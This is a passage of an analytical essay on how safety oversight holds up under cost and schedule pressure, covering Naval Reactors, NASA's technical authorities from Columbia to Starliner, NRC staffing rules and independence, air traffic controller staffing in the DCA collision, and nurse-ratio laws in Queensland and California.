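Naval Reactors, the office that runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, protects safety differently, by giving its director unusual power and a long time in the job. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the office in 1948 and led it for almost 34 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved the position by executive order, and Congress put the order's provisions into law in 1984 and again in 1999.

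*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* (Bowman, 2003) describes the arrangement from the director's perspective. The director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years and is also a deputy administrator in the Energy Department's nuclear security agency. An eight-year term outlasts most presidents and nearly all Navy secretaries, so waiting for a stubborn director to leave is a poor strategy. Having authority in both departments also makes it harder for either one to dismantle the position in a reorganisation. The director can still be fired, but a president would need Congress to abolish the position.

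At Naval Reactors, Bowman wants every manager to be responsible for safety, which is close to what Rasmussen recommended. SUBSAFE relies instead on a strong separate safety office. Naval Reactors engineers first decide which solutions are technically acceptable, then look for one that fits the budget and schedule. If they need more money or time, they ask for it. A small group still checks independently that staff aren't getting used to dangerous shortcuts. Bowman reported that nuclear-powered ships had travelled more than 128 million miles without a reactor accident.

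That figure comes from the head of the programme, and it doesn't show how often Naval Reactors delayed a ship over a safety concern. The design also depends heavily on the director. A good director can resist an admiral who wants a ship back early, but a bad one could stay in the job for eight years.

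## NASA's separate technical authority after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's budgets, schedule and organisation as much weight as the foam. Its main organisational recommendation was to take control of technical requirements away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, as the Navy had done for submarines.

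### A decade of cuts

NASA's budget lost 13% of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002, but the shuttle budget lost about 40%. The International Space Station had priority, and from 1994 the White House budget office made NASA pay for the station's cost overruns out of its human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. Congress and contractors resisted closing any of NASA's centres, so managers saved money mainly by cutting the shuttle workforce.

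| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 1997 | 2002 | Change, 1993–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 26,310 | 17,281 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA staff | 3,781 | 2,195 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA staff at headquarters (included above) | 120 | 20 | 12 | −90% |

Some of the cuts probably did make the programme more efficient. A 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that the early cuts had not significantly affected the programme's basic capabilities. Some people also thought NASA had overreacted to the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 by adding too many layers of inspection.

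A 1995 advisory report led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, went further, calling the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommending much less NASA oversight and a smaller safety and quality organisation, "without reducing safety". NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that Congress created in 1968 after the Apollo 1 fire, replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

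José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was removing the checks in which government and contractor engineers caught each other's errors. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme from headquarters, resigned over a plan to move its management to Johnson Space Center in Houston. NASA went ahead anyway, and in 1996 it signed a contract that gave a private company, United Space Alliance, many of the inspections NASA staff had done. These critics used about every channel they had but could not stop the cuts. NASA decided in early 2000 that the cuts had gone too far and started hiring again.

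### A fixed date and a missing photograph

By 2001 the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The plan scheduled Node 2, a module that would complete the American core of the station, for launch on February 19, 2004. Managers thought the date was reasonable at the time and assumed they could move it if necessary.

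Delays then used up the spare time, but NASA did not change the date. By late summer 2002, meeting it required ten flights in less than 16 months, although the plan had started from a limit of four station flights a year. More than half the slides in the programme managers' monthly briefings to the administrator covered the days of margin left before Node 2. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. To recover time, the two programmes scheduled holiday work, reduced some tests and inspections, and did more tasks in parallel. When the Board asked about schedule pressure, several senior managers denied that there was any, but the workforce described a great deal, and the Board believed the workforce.

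In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank came off during another launch. Managers had always classified such losses as "in-flight anomalies", but this time they chose a less serious category. They also let the deadline for finding the cause slip until after *Columbia*'s flight. It is hard to prove that the schedule caused them to choose the lower category, but treating the foam as a serious anomaly would have threatened the launch date, and the people who classified it worked for the programme that had to meet that date.

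Film of *Columbia*'s launch showed the foam hitting the wing, but not how much damage it had done. NASA staff made three separate attempts to get pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which the military could have taken. The manager in charge of the mission couldn't find anyone who would state a formal requirement for the pictures, and dropped the request. The engineers assessing the damage couldn't show that they needed pictures without evidence of serious damage, which only pictures could provide. One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted a protest email but never sent it. A later study concluded that another shuttle might have rescued the crew if NASA had recognised the damage early enough.

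Safety staff attended the meetings but did little to press the engineers' case. The shuttle programme in effect bought safety work from offices at NASA's centres, so a programme manager who needed savings could buy less of it. The safety office at headquarters wrote policy but didn't directly command the staff at the centres. Safety staff also had little capacity to run their own analyses and depended on the programme's engineers for the facts. A safety officer would therefore have needed unusual courage, and probably better data than anyone had, to stop a flight. The check was fail-open, meaning that the mission continued if safety staff said nothing.

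### The Board's remedy

The Board recommended an independent technical authority, in a passage reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, on the reason: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would set technical standards for the whole shuttle programme and be the only body that could grant waivers from them. It would run the hazard reporting systems, analyse trends and risks, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so in 2002 the authority, not the programme, would have classified the foam. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

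Besides a separate technical authority, the Board wanted an independent safety programme and a reorganised office to make sure all the parts of the shuttle worked together. NASA would have to prepare a detailed plan for all three before the shuttle flew again.

Funding the technical authority from headquarters protects it from a programme manager, but not from headquarters itself. This is a serious gap because headquarters had promoted the 2004 date and had lost 90% of its own shuttle staff. An administrator under pressure from the White House could cut the budget of a centrally funded authority more easily than a programme manager could.

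### What NASA built

NASA first introduced an independent technical authority in 2004 and 2005, and gave the role to its chief engineer. The chief engineer gave warrants to senior engineers, each of whom controlled the standards for one system or engineering discipline. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, soon replaced the warrants with the arrangement that NASA has largely kept since. There are now three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and crew health. Most of the people involved work at NASA's centres, report through the centres' management instead of to the programme manager, and are paid from outside the programme's budget.

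A programme manager needs the relevant authority's agreement to depart from a technical requirement. If they can't agree, the dispute goes up through both chains of command, to the administrator if necessary. Griffin's reorganisation kept technical authorities closer to the work than a headquarters office would have been, but it also made them depend on centre directors, who want their centres to win and keep projects. Griffin didn't need Congress's approval for the change, and a later administrator could weaken the authority the same way.

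The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, created in 2003, provides the independent analysis that the safety offices lack. It runs its own tests and calculations with specialists from across NASA and outside, and engineers who are worried about a project can ask it for help. It supplies evidence, which *Columbia*'s engineers badly needed, but it doesn't own requirements or grant waivers.

Two shuttle decisions tested the new system. In June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, who had resigned a decade earlier, opposed the next launch of *Discovery* because foam might still damage it. Griffin overruled them. They recorded their objections but didn't try to block the launch, because the crew could take shelter on the space station. *Discovery* returned safely. NASA's leadership had heard the objections and knew who made them, which was a real improvement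 on concerns left in an unsent email, but the launch still went ahead. In February 2009, after a valve had broken on an earlier flight, a readiness review lasting almost 14 hours called for more testing, which delayed the launch by about a month. This is better evidence that the constraint could hold, though the delay was fairly short.

### Starliner

In 2014 NASA hired Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Under both fixed-price contracts, NASA was buying a service rather than a vehicle. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on June 5, 2024. Five thrusters failed on the way, and the capsule temporarily lost the ability to move forward. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts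 should come home in Starliner or wait for a SpaceX capsule.

Bringing the astronauts home in Starliner would have kept Boeing's programme on course. Boeing had already spent $1.6 billion of its own money on it, and NASA wanted two working providers. Waiting for the SpaceX flight meant extending an eight-day visit to more than eight months and taking two other astronauts off that flight.

NASA (2024) described its agency flight readiness review as the meeting "where any formal dissents are presented and reconciled". In summer 2024, officials responded to rumours of formal dissents at a briefing about ten days before the Starliner decision. They said nobody could dissent yet because there was no consensus to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, the agency's safety chief, said most people just wanted more work done, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024).

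At the August 24 review, every organisation that voted chose to bring Starliner back empty. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA: Starliner Will Return Empty, Still Confident in Boeing* (2024) lists the voters, which included all three technical authorities, the Engineering and Safety Center, the Flight Operations Directorate, the station and commercial crew programmes, and the directors of four centres. Tests had shown that a Teflon part in the thrusters could swell and block the flow of propellant, but engineers couldn't predict how much use would cause a failure. NASA (2024) explained that the uncertainty and "lack of expert concurrence" didn't meet its requirements for human spaceflight.

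That reason makes the constraint fail-closed, because the crew couldn't use the capsule without agreement that it was safe. In 2003, the lack of agreement about *Columbia*'s wing had changed nothing. NASA also gave up something valuable, in a decision that officials called very close, according to SpaceNews. Ken Bowersox, who chaired the review, had thought until the final week that the engineers might get their answers in time.

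The technical authorities' share of the credit is less clear. The vote was unanimous, so nobody had to overrule a programme manager, and the authorities' power to refuse was not tested. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle programme manager, told SpacePolicyOnline that he had expected more disagreement. The availability of a SpaceX capsule also helped. If Starliner had been the only way home, NASA would have found it much harder to act on the same uncertainty.

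NASA managers said in September 2024 that the discussions had been tense but not heated, but some of the 66 people NASA's investigators later interviewed described them differently. One recalled yelling in meetings, and another called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to prove it was safe. *Columbia*'s engineers had likewise had to show that the shuttle was unsafe. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), which describes the investigators' 312-page report, quotes an interviewee who said that holding an opposing view felt like "pushing a rock uphill".

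According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026), the roles of the commercial crew programme, the station programme and Boeing overlapped, so it was unclear who had authority to decide. Staff saw leaders in the crew programme and at Boeing as dismissive of dissent, and NASA teams outside the programme felt shut out of critical decisions. The known dissent therefore seems to have come up informally, in long, badly organised meetings. Engineers outside the programme got a proper vote only after 11 weeks.

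Starliner landed safely without a crew in September, but a thruster on the crew capsule failed during the return, and one more failure in the same direction of control would have killed anyone aboard. The safe landing does not show that NASA was too cautious, because NASA could not have known in August whether astronauts would survive the return.

### The launch nobody stopped

The constraint failed earlier, when NASA decided to launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and testing before the first flight in 2019 had shown that they might get hotter than their qualification limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. The propulsion system also didn't meet the requirement that it still be able to perform the burn to leave orbit after two failures. That flaw dated from early in development, but nobody identified it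 until shortly before the crewed launch.

A waiver process existed, but the people running it didn't know enough about the vehicle. According to Aerospace America, investigators found that NASA's "limited touch" approach to the contract had left the agency without the knowledge needed to confidently certify a spacecraft to carry people. Investigations of earlier anomalies had often stopped before reaching the root cause. An authority that owns the requirements can't do much with them if the contractor holds most of the information.

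The schedule made this worse. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch, because the date kept slipping a little at a time. Starliner's managers never had a good moment to stop and redo a test, and neither had *Columbia*'s, who worked towards a fixed date. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator when it published the report in February 2026, said that staff believed managers in the crew programme could succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA concluded that the aim of having two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

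The power to classify an event, which the Board had wanted to give to the technical authority, mattered again in 2024, when NASA didn't declare a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" after Starliner's thrusters failed. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that a declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office. Members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said that without one, it was unclear for far too long who was responsible for the risk. NASA finally classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, in February 2026, about 20 months after the failure. The panel has recommended a rule that would make timely declarations mandatory. This seems a useful, low-cost fix, because bringing in independent investigators would no longer depend on managers choosing to do so.

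### Losing the people who know

NASA lost many of its experienced staff in 2025, through incentives to retire and a hiring freeze. The White House had proposed cutting the agency's budget for fiscal year 2026 by about a quarter, to $18.8 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026, after many people had already left. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* summarises the safety panel's annual report for 2025, in which the panel expected the workforce to fall to roughly 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960. The panel doubted NASA would keep the capacity to oversee complex risks. It also said budget cuts had pushed the space station "to the brink of safe operations".

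According to NASA's summary of the report, the panel treats staffing, contracts, budgets and technical authority as connected problems. Fixed-price contracts such as Starliner's already give NASA's engineers less information about a vehicle. When experienced engineers also leave, fewer people remain who can ask the right questions, which would weaken the technical authority. However, the panel's warning is still a forecast, and the Starliner failures came before the 2025 departures. Isaacman accepted much of the criticism and said NASA would rebuild its skills, partly by turning contractor jobs into civil service ones.

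More direct evidence comes from Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, which builds and runs many of NASA's science missions. In January 2026 Congress ordered a study of the cuts there, and the National Academies published *Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard* (2026) on December 4. According to Cartier (2026), in *Cuts and Closures Compromised Goddard's Mission*, the assessment found that the loss of staff and the rapid consolidation of buildings had compromised the centre's ability to manage future missions safely and successfully. Most of Goddard's missions carry no crew, so the finding doesn't show that astronauts are in more danger, but the centre needs experienced engineers for the same kind of checking.

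The safety panel has a legal basis and a record of good warnings, but it can only advise. In its 2025 report, it concluded that Artemis III, then planned as a Moon landing, involved too many firsts for NASA to carry it out with adequate safety margins. NASA announced major changes to the Artemis programme two days after the report came out, though Isaacman suggested the timing was a coincidence. By October 2026 the landing had moved to Artemis IV, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reported that the panel was about to recommend that NASA re-examine that plan too.

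## Minimum staffing in nuclear control rooms, air traffic control and hospitals

NASA's technical authorities can refuse a waiver, but no law sets how many engineers they must have, so the agency broke no staffing rule when it lost many of its experienced people in 2025. US nuclear regulations, by contrast, set a minimum number of licensed operators for the control room at all times, and a plant may not run without them. Air traffic control and some hospitals also tie the amount of work to the number of staff present. Their rules are looser, but there is better evidence about what a minimum achieves in hospitals.

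### The crew in the control room

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, introduced the minimum in July 1983 in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted after operators misunderstood what the plant was doing. Section 50.54(m) of its regulations requires each shift to include licensed operators, who may handle the controls, and licensed senior operators, who may also direct the others. NRC rules forbid companies to let anyone else handle the controls, with narrow exceptions such as supervised trainees.

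| Site | Minimum with all reactors shut down | Minimum with all reactors running |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 1 senior operator, 1 operator | 2 senior operators, 2 operators |
| Two reactors, one control room | 1 senior operator, 2 operators | 2 senior operators, 3 operators |
| Two reactors, two control rooms | 1 senior operator, 2 operators | 3 senior operators, 4 operators |
| Three reactors, three control rooms | 1 senior operator, 3 operators | 4 senior operators, 6 operators |

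While a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls. The rest of the crew may be elsewhere on the site.

A plant with one running reactor therefore needs four licensed people around the clock, or 672 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that takes 17 people, not counting cover for holidays, illness and training. A new operator usually needs well over a year of training. A company could try to save money by covering the same hours with fewer people on longer shifts, so the NRC also limits working hours. The limits are 16 hours in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48 hours and 72 in any seven days, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Workers must also get a minimum number of days off or average no more than 54 hours a week over several weeks. At 54 hours each, the plant still needs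 13 licensed people, even if they would accept more overtime.

In 2010 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, asked the NRC to drop the minimum days off. According to the Federal Register (2011), it argued that the fatigue rules impeded "many safety-beneficial practices" and made workers' lives worse. As a compromise, the NRC kept the days off but let plants choose instead to limit workers to an average of 54 hours a week.

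If an operator falls ill, a plant's licence conditions typically allow the crew to stay below the minimum for up to two hours, provided managers act immediately to fill the gap. Someone from the previous shift usually stays on. If that would break the limits on working hours, the plant needs a waiver, and saving money isn't an acceptable reason for one. NRC's *10 CFR 26, Final Rule, Reg Analysis, Appendix 3* restricts waivers to cases where the extra hours prevent or reduce a danger to safety, or maintain security. A shift manager or senior site manager must decide that the waiver is necessary, and a supervisor must assess the worker within the four hours beforehand, according to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*. Reporting rules in the eCFR also require the plant to send the NRC an annual summary of its waivers.

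The people who grant these waivers work for the plant, which is a weakness. But they have to give a safety reason and then tell the regulator, so routine use would be hard to hide. The surface fleet's mitigation plans required neither a safety reason nor a report to a regulator.

The NRC can also grant exemptions, and it has relaxed limits on working hours more readily than crew-size requirements. In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, it let plants that applied work their staff for up to 86 hours a week. In January 2026, it let the Palisades plant in Michigan, which was returning to service after closing in 2022, use the looser limits that normally apply during maintenance shutdowns for 60 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK*. That exemption covered maintenance staff and some radiation and chemistry staff, but not the reactor operators. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear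 Plant Workers Get Overtime Exemption for Two Months* (2026) reports a second exemption in March.

The NRC has proposed making one kind of exception automatic. The law firm Pillsbury describes a June 2026 proposal that would let a plant use its own fatigue controls for up to 60 days, without repeated waiver requests, when outside events force staff to stay on site. This may be sensible during a hurricane or an epidemic, but 60 days is long enough that fatigue could build up.

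Reactors rarely stop for lack of operators, probably because companies know the minimum crew size years in advance and hire for it. If so, the rule works mainly through the budget, by preventing managers from cutting the required control room staff. There are few dated events in which a plant gave up power production to obey the rule, so it is hard to say how often the rule has cost a company anything.

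### Smaller crews for newer reactors

A fixed staffing minimum suits the reactors regulators wrote it for. The NRC recognizes in its guidance that automation and new designs will change how many people a plant needs and what they do, and the guidance sets out how reviewers should judge exemption requests. Applicants must submit a staffing plan and analyses that justify it.

NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, went through this process because it wanted to run up to 12 reactors from one control room, and the NRC's table covers at most three. It tested whether crews in a simulator could keep up with demanding combinations of failures at several reactors. The NRC accepted a crew of six and later, after more analysis, a crew of three.

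A newer set of rules, Part 53, took effect in April 2026. It drops the table and lets the company propose its own number. If a plant would need its operators to act during an accident, the company must explain how their numbers, positions and qualifications will keep the plant safe in every mode of operation. It must support this with human factors engineering, the study of what people can reliably do with the equipment and time they have (eCFR). A design that meets the criteria for a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", roughly one that can cope with an accident without its operators, can use staff with a more general licence (eCFR). In September 2026 the NRC also proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, as part of an overhaul that would apply to existing plants too (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

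This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that staffing floors protect waste. It rightly requires the company to show that fewer people can do the job before it uses fewer. But the new rule is much harder to enforce. Any inspector can see that three people are on duty where the law requires four, but judging a simulator study takes specialists in human performance with the time to find its weak points, so the control room's protection depends on how well staffed the regulator is.

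### A regulator without a minimum

On paper, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has most of the protections an overseer could want. It was created by statute, its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and the companies it regulates pay for nearly all its work. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* puts its fee-based funds at $928 million out of $999 million for fiscal year 2026, or about 93%.

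The fees protect it less than that share suggests, because Congress still decides each year how much the agency may spend. FedScoop reports that for fiscal year 2027, the White House proposed cutting the agency's appropriations by 8.1% and its workforce by 196 full-time posts, or 7%. The agency's inspector general would lose 24.2%. Reactor owners pay the fees, so they have little reason to object to a smaller regulator.

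Staff departures are a more urgent problem than money. If 196 posts are 7% of the total, the NRC has a budget for about 2,800, but in spring 2026 it expected to use only about 2,280 that year, so it could lose the 196 posts without dismissing anyone. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, reports a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. In the six months to March 2026, the NRC hired 17 people and lost 289.

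In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress let the agency hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. By July 2026, GAO found, the agency had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people and hadn't used the other two powers. Officials said they first needed to finish a reorganisation and a planning tool that would identify the most important gaps, and they had postponed the tool several times. Meanwhile, a presidential order on federal hiring required the agency to set up a committee to oversee recruitment. An overseer with a guaranteed income can still be short of staff if it can't, or doesn't, hire.

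The agency hopes that software will help. Its deputy chief AI officer, Basia Sall, said that AI was shortening licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The time saved could make up for some of the lost staff if experienced engineers check the results, but those engineers are also the most likely to be near retirement.

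NRC licensing is fail-closed, because a new reactor can't operate without a licence and a shortage of reviewers delays it. Inspection of existing reactors is fail-open, because a reactor doesn't shut down if an inspector leaves. The NRC stations resident inspectors at each operating plant, where they can walk into the control room on any day. It moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. There are usually at least two per plant, but that number is set by agency policy. When a government shutdown began in October 2025, the NRC failed to complete some of that year's planned inspections, and the reactors kept running. The inspection plan was deliberately generous, so the missed inspections don't prove that any plant went without essential checks.

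The pressure on licensing has come mainly from the White House. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on extending the life of an old one. The order enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees the agency may collect for a review. Fee funding should make a regulator independent, but the cap uses it to hurry the NRC, which loses money when a review runs over.

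Three weeks later the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chair, without giving a reason. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection looks much weaker after the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision.

By late 2026 the agency was rewriting most of its rules. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter with a count of 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, and a question about whether anyone had assessed their combined effect on safety. Rasmussen's warning about defences that decay together applies here. In October the agency set fixed schedules for hearings in which members of the public contest a licence. It expects most to take about a year and the simplest about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month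 Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will also start before the staff finish their technical review.

In November the agency narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that Congress created by statute. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a rule that concentrates the committee's reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other important safety questions. The committee's chairman supports the change, and it does seem wasteful to have eminent engineers review another copy of a familiar design. But the agency was able to shrink the committee's job without changing its legal status, and what the committee reviews now depends heavily on who decides what counts as novel.

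Defenders of the reforms have a serious case, because nuclear licensing was slow and expensive, and delay also harms people if the alternative is a coal plant. Congress asked for faster reviews in the ADVANCE Act, and the hearing rule leaves the standards for a licence unchanged. At a hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) in May, supporters pointed to the NRC's fastest ever second renewal of a reactor licence. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, has defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that soaring demand for electricity requires regulators to move faster.

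No one has shown that a hurried review has let through a dangerous reactor, and it would take years to find out. A better early sign that reviews are still rigorous would be the NRC refusing an application, or holding it past its deadline, because its engineers aren't satisfied. The NRC refused an application from the reactor company Oklo in January 2022 for lack of safety information, but it had more staff then, and no president had yet dismissed a commissioner.

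### Slowing traffic when controllers are short

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, has no minimum-staffing table like the NRC's. When a facility is short of controllers, managers slow the traffic. They can require more distance between aircraft entering its airspace, give flights later departure times, or stop departures to an airport. For example, if an approach facility that normally handles 40 arrivals an hour can manage only 30, ten aircraft an hour wait on the ground at other airports, which delays passengers but is safe. This is a capacity-linked limit, but a loose one, because officials decide how much to slow the traffic and don't have to follow a formula.

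The FAA used the same idea on a national scale in November 2025. A government shutdown had left controllers working without pay since the start of October, and more of them were calling in sick or taking other work. The agency ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports by 4% on November 7, with the cut due to rise to 10% a week later. Officials froze it at 6% when the shutdown ended on November 12, lowered it to 3% on November 15 and lifted it on November 17. The number of facilities reporting a staff shortage had fallen from 81 on November 8 to one on November 16.

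The constraint stayed in place, but it led to thousands of cancelled flights and a great deal of public anger. It was also crude, because every airport on the list had to make the same percentage cut regardless of staffing in its own tower. Some critics suspected that the government wanted to pressure Congress, which is hard to rule out because cancelled flights were among the shutdown's most visible effects. Airlines didn't fully comply, and on some days they cancelled far fewer flights than the order required. Even so, officials restored flights as controllers returned, which is how a limit tied to capacity should work.

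### One controller, two jobs

Slowing traffic annoys airlines and passengers, and a tower can avoid it by *combining positions*, or giving one controller work that two would otherwise share. This is normal and often harmless on a quiet night. It is also the easiest response to any staff shortage because it needs no outside approval and delays no one, and it can become a habit even when there is no shortage.

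On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters at the time. According to Flying's *Abnormal ATC Staffing Conditions in Tower During D.C. Midair*, a leaked FAA report called the staffing "not normal". Many people concluded that the tower was short of controllers.

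The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, came to a different view. Its chairwoman presented the analysis to Congress in February 2026 in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), which begins with the factors investigators had ruled out. The tower as a whole had fewer controllers than its target, but the number on duty that evening was adequate and met FAA directives. A supervisor and four qualified controllers were present, and the supervisor could have staffed the two positions separately but did not.

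The controller's workload was still heavy. He handled between 7 and 12 aircraft during the 20 minutes before the collision. He told investigators that 10 to 15 minutes before it, with about 10 aircraft to handle, he had felt "a little overwhelmed" and had thought of asking for a second controller. Then a helicopter left and he decided that he could manage. In the last two minutes there were 29 radio transmissions, or about one every four seconds. With 12 aircraft on the frequency, splitting the positions would have given one controller seven aeroplanes and another five helicopters. The Board concluded that the traffic required separate positions, and that separating them might have given the helicopter crew a better and earlier warning.

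The rules made it too easy to combine the positions. The tower's procedures set hours when the positions should normally be separate but let the supervisor decide otherwise. Until June 2024, staff had to record a reason for combining them. The tower then dropped that requirement, in effect letting supervisors waive the rule without explanation, so Homendy's investigators couldn't establish why someone had combined the positions earlier that day. Some controllers preferred combined positions because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague, so the habit may have owed as much to Rasmussen's effort gradient as to pressure to save staff.

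The supervisor was also poorly placed to notice the danger. He had been working for more than four hours, over two of them as supervisor, and later recalled only one helicopter at a time in the preceding hour. The union agreement limits controllers to about two hours without a break, and managers enforce it strictly, but it doesn't cover supervisors. The Board judged that he was probably less alert after working so long, and recommended time limits for supervisors and a tool to help them judge risk. Both the tower and the nuclear industry protect operators better than the people who oversee them.

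The tower had asked the regional approach facility for more space between arriving aircraft but hadn't received it, so controllers were sending some arrivals to a second runway. The jet was one of them, and its new path crossed the helicopter route. The request was a way to limit traffic to what the tower could handle, but it failed open, meaning that aircraft kept coming when nobody granted it.

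Workload was only part of the cause. The NTSB also blamed the FAA's failure to review helicopter routes or act on earlier warnings, and a reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other "in order to promote efficient traffic flow". A second controller might not have saved anyone, but staffing that night would have met a rule that only required enough people in the building.

### Queensland's nurse ratios

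Hospital deaths, unlike reactor accidents and air crashes, are common enough to show whether a staffing rule saves lives, and researchers have studied nurse numbers for decades. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, an overview of the research, reports strong evidence linking fewer nurses to more deaths and falls. But most studies, including almost all of the 35 in a 2014 review it describes, compared hospitals at a single point in time. These comparisons can mislead because hospitals with more nurses may also have more money, better doctors or healthier patients.

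*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* compares patients whose wards supplied more than 90% of the nursing hours they needed with all other patients, in a sample of 183,085 from eight hospitals in Catalonia. The well-covered patients had a 59% lower risk of death, too large a difference to credit to nurses alone. This simple comparison is misleading because sicker patients are more likely to die anyway and also need more nursing hours, so a ward with the same staff covers a smaller share of their needs.

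Studies that follow the same wards over time give stronger evidence of cause and effect. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* analyzes 626,313 admissions to 185 units in four English hospital groups. Each day of a patient's first five on which the ward had fewer registered nurses than its own average was associated with a rise of about 8% in the patient's hazard of death. This estimate is more believable, though an unusually busy day could still cause both the shortage and some of the deaths.

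The closest thing to a controlled test comes from Queensland, Australia. In July 2016 the state required medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals to average at least one nurse for every four patients during the day and one for every seven at night. In a 2021 *Lancet* study, Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared these hospitals with 28 that the rule didn't cover. They surveyed nurses about their workloads and examined the records of about 490,000 patients from before the change and two years after it.

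Workloads fell from about 4.8 patients per nurse to 4.4 in the regulated hospitals and barely changed in the comparison hospitals. The odds of dying within 30 days of admission fell by 11% in the regulated hospitals, after adjustment for differences between patients (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). They rose by 7% in the comparison hospitals, but that change could be due to chance. If the odds would have risen equally in the regulated hospitals without the rule, the rule reduced them by about 17% (0.89 ÷ 1.07 = 0.83). Readmissions rose in the comparison hospitals and stayed level in the regulated ones. Hospital stays became shorter in both groups, with a larger drop in the regulated hospitals.

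The extra nurses cost an estimated A$33 million over two years, while shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved an estimated A$69 million. Those savings are mostly the value of freed beds. A hospital that fills the beds with new patients treats more people but doesn't see the money, so a finance director may reasonably give the savings less weight than a health minister would.

The study has several weaknesses. The state chose which hospitals to regulate, and the regulated group already had much better staffing than the comparison group. With only one measurement before the rule and one after, the study cannot show whether the two groups were already diverging. An 11% fall in the odds of death is also large for a change of less than half a patient per nurse. Some of it may reflect other improvements at the same hospitals, or nurses staying in their jobs because the work had become bearable.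 The study is still the best available reason to think that a legal minimum can save lives, because it measured what happened after a government imposed one.

### California and the critics

California passed a law on nurse-to-patient ratios in hospitals in 1999 and began enforcing it in 2004, with a limit of six patients per nurse on general wards and two in intensive care. The limits apply at all times, including meal breaks, so hospitals need extra nurses to cover breaks.

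The limit on general wards was due to fall to five patients per nurse in January 2005, but Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration suspended the change at the last moment, citing a shortage of nurses and the cost to hospitals. The nurses' union sued, and in March a judge ruled that the administration had exceeded its authority, so the stricter limit took effect. The rule held because an outside body, representing people with a strong interest in it, went to court to enforce it. The state did relax the ratios in December 2020, when it gave hospitals temporary waivers during a surge of Covid-19.

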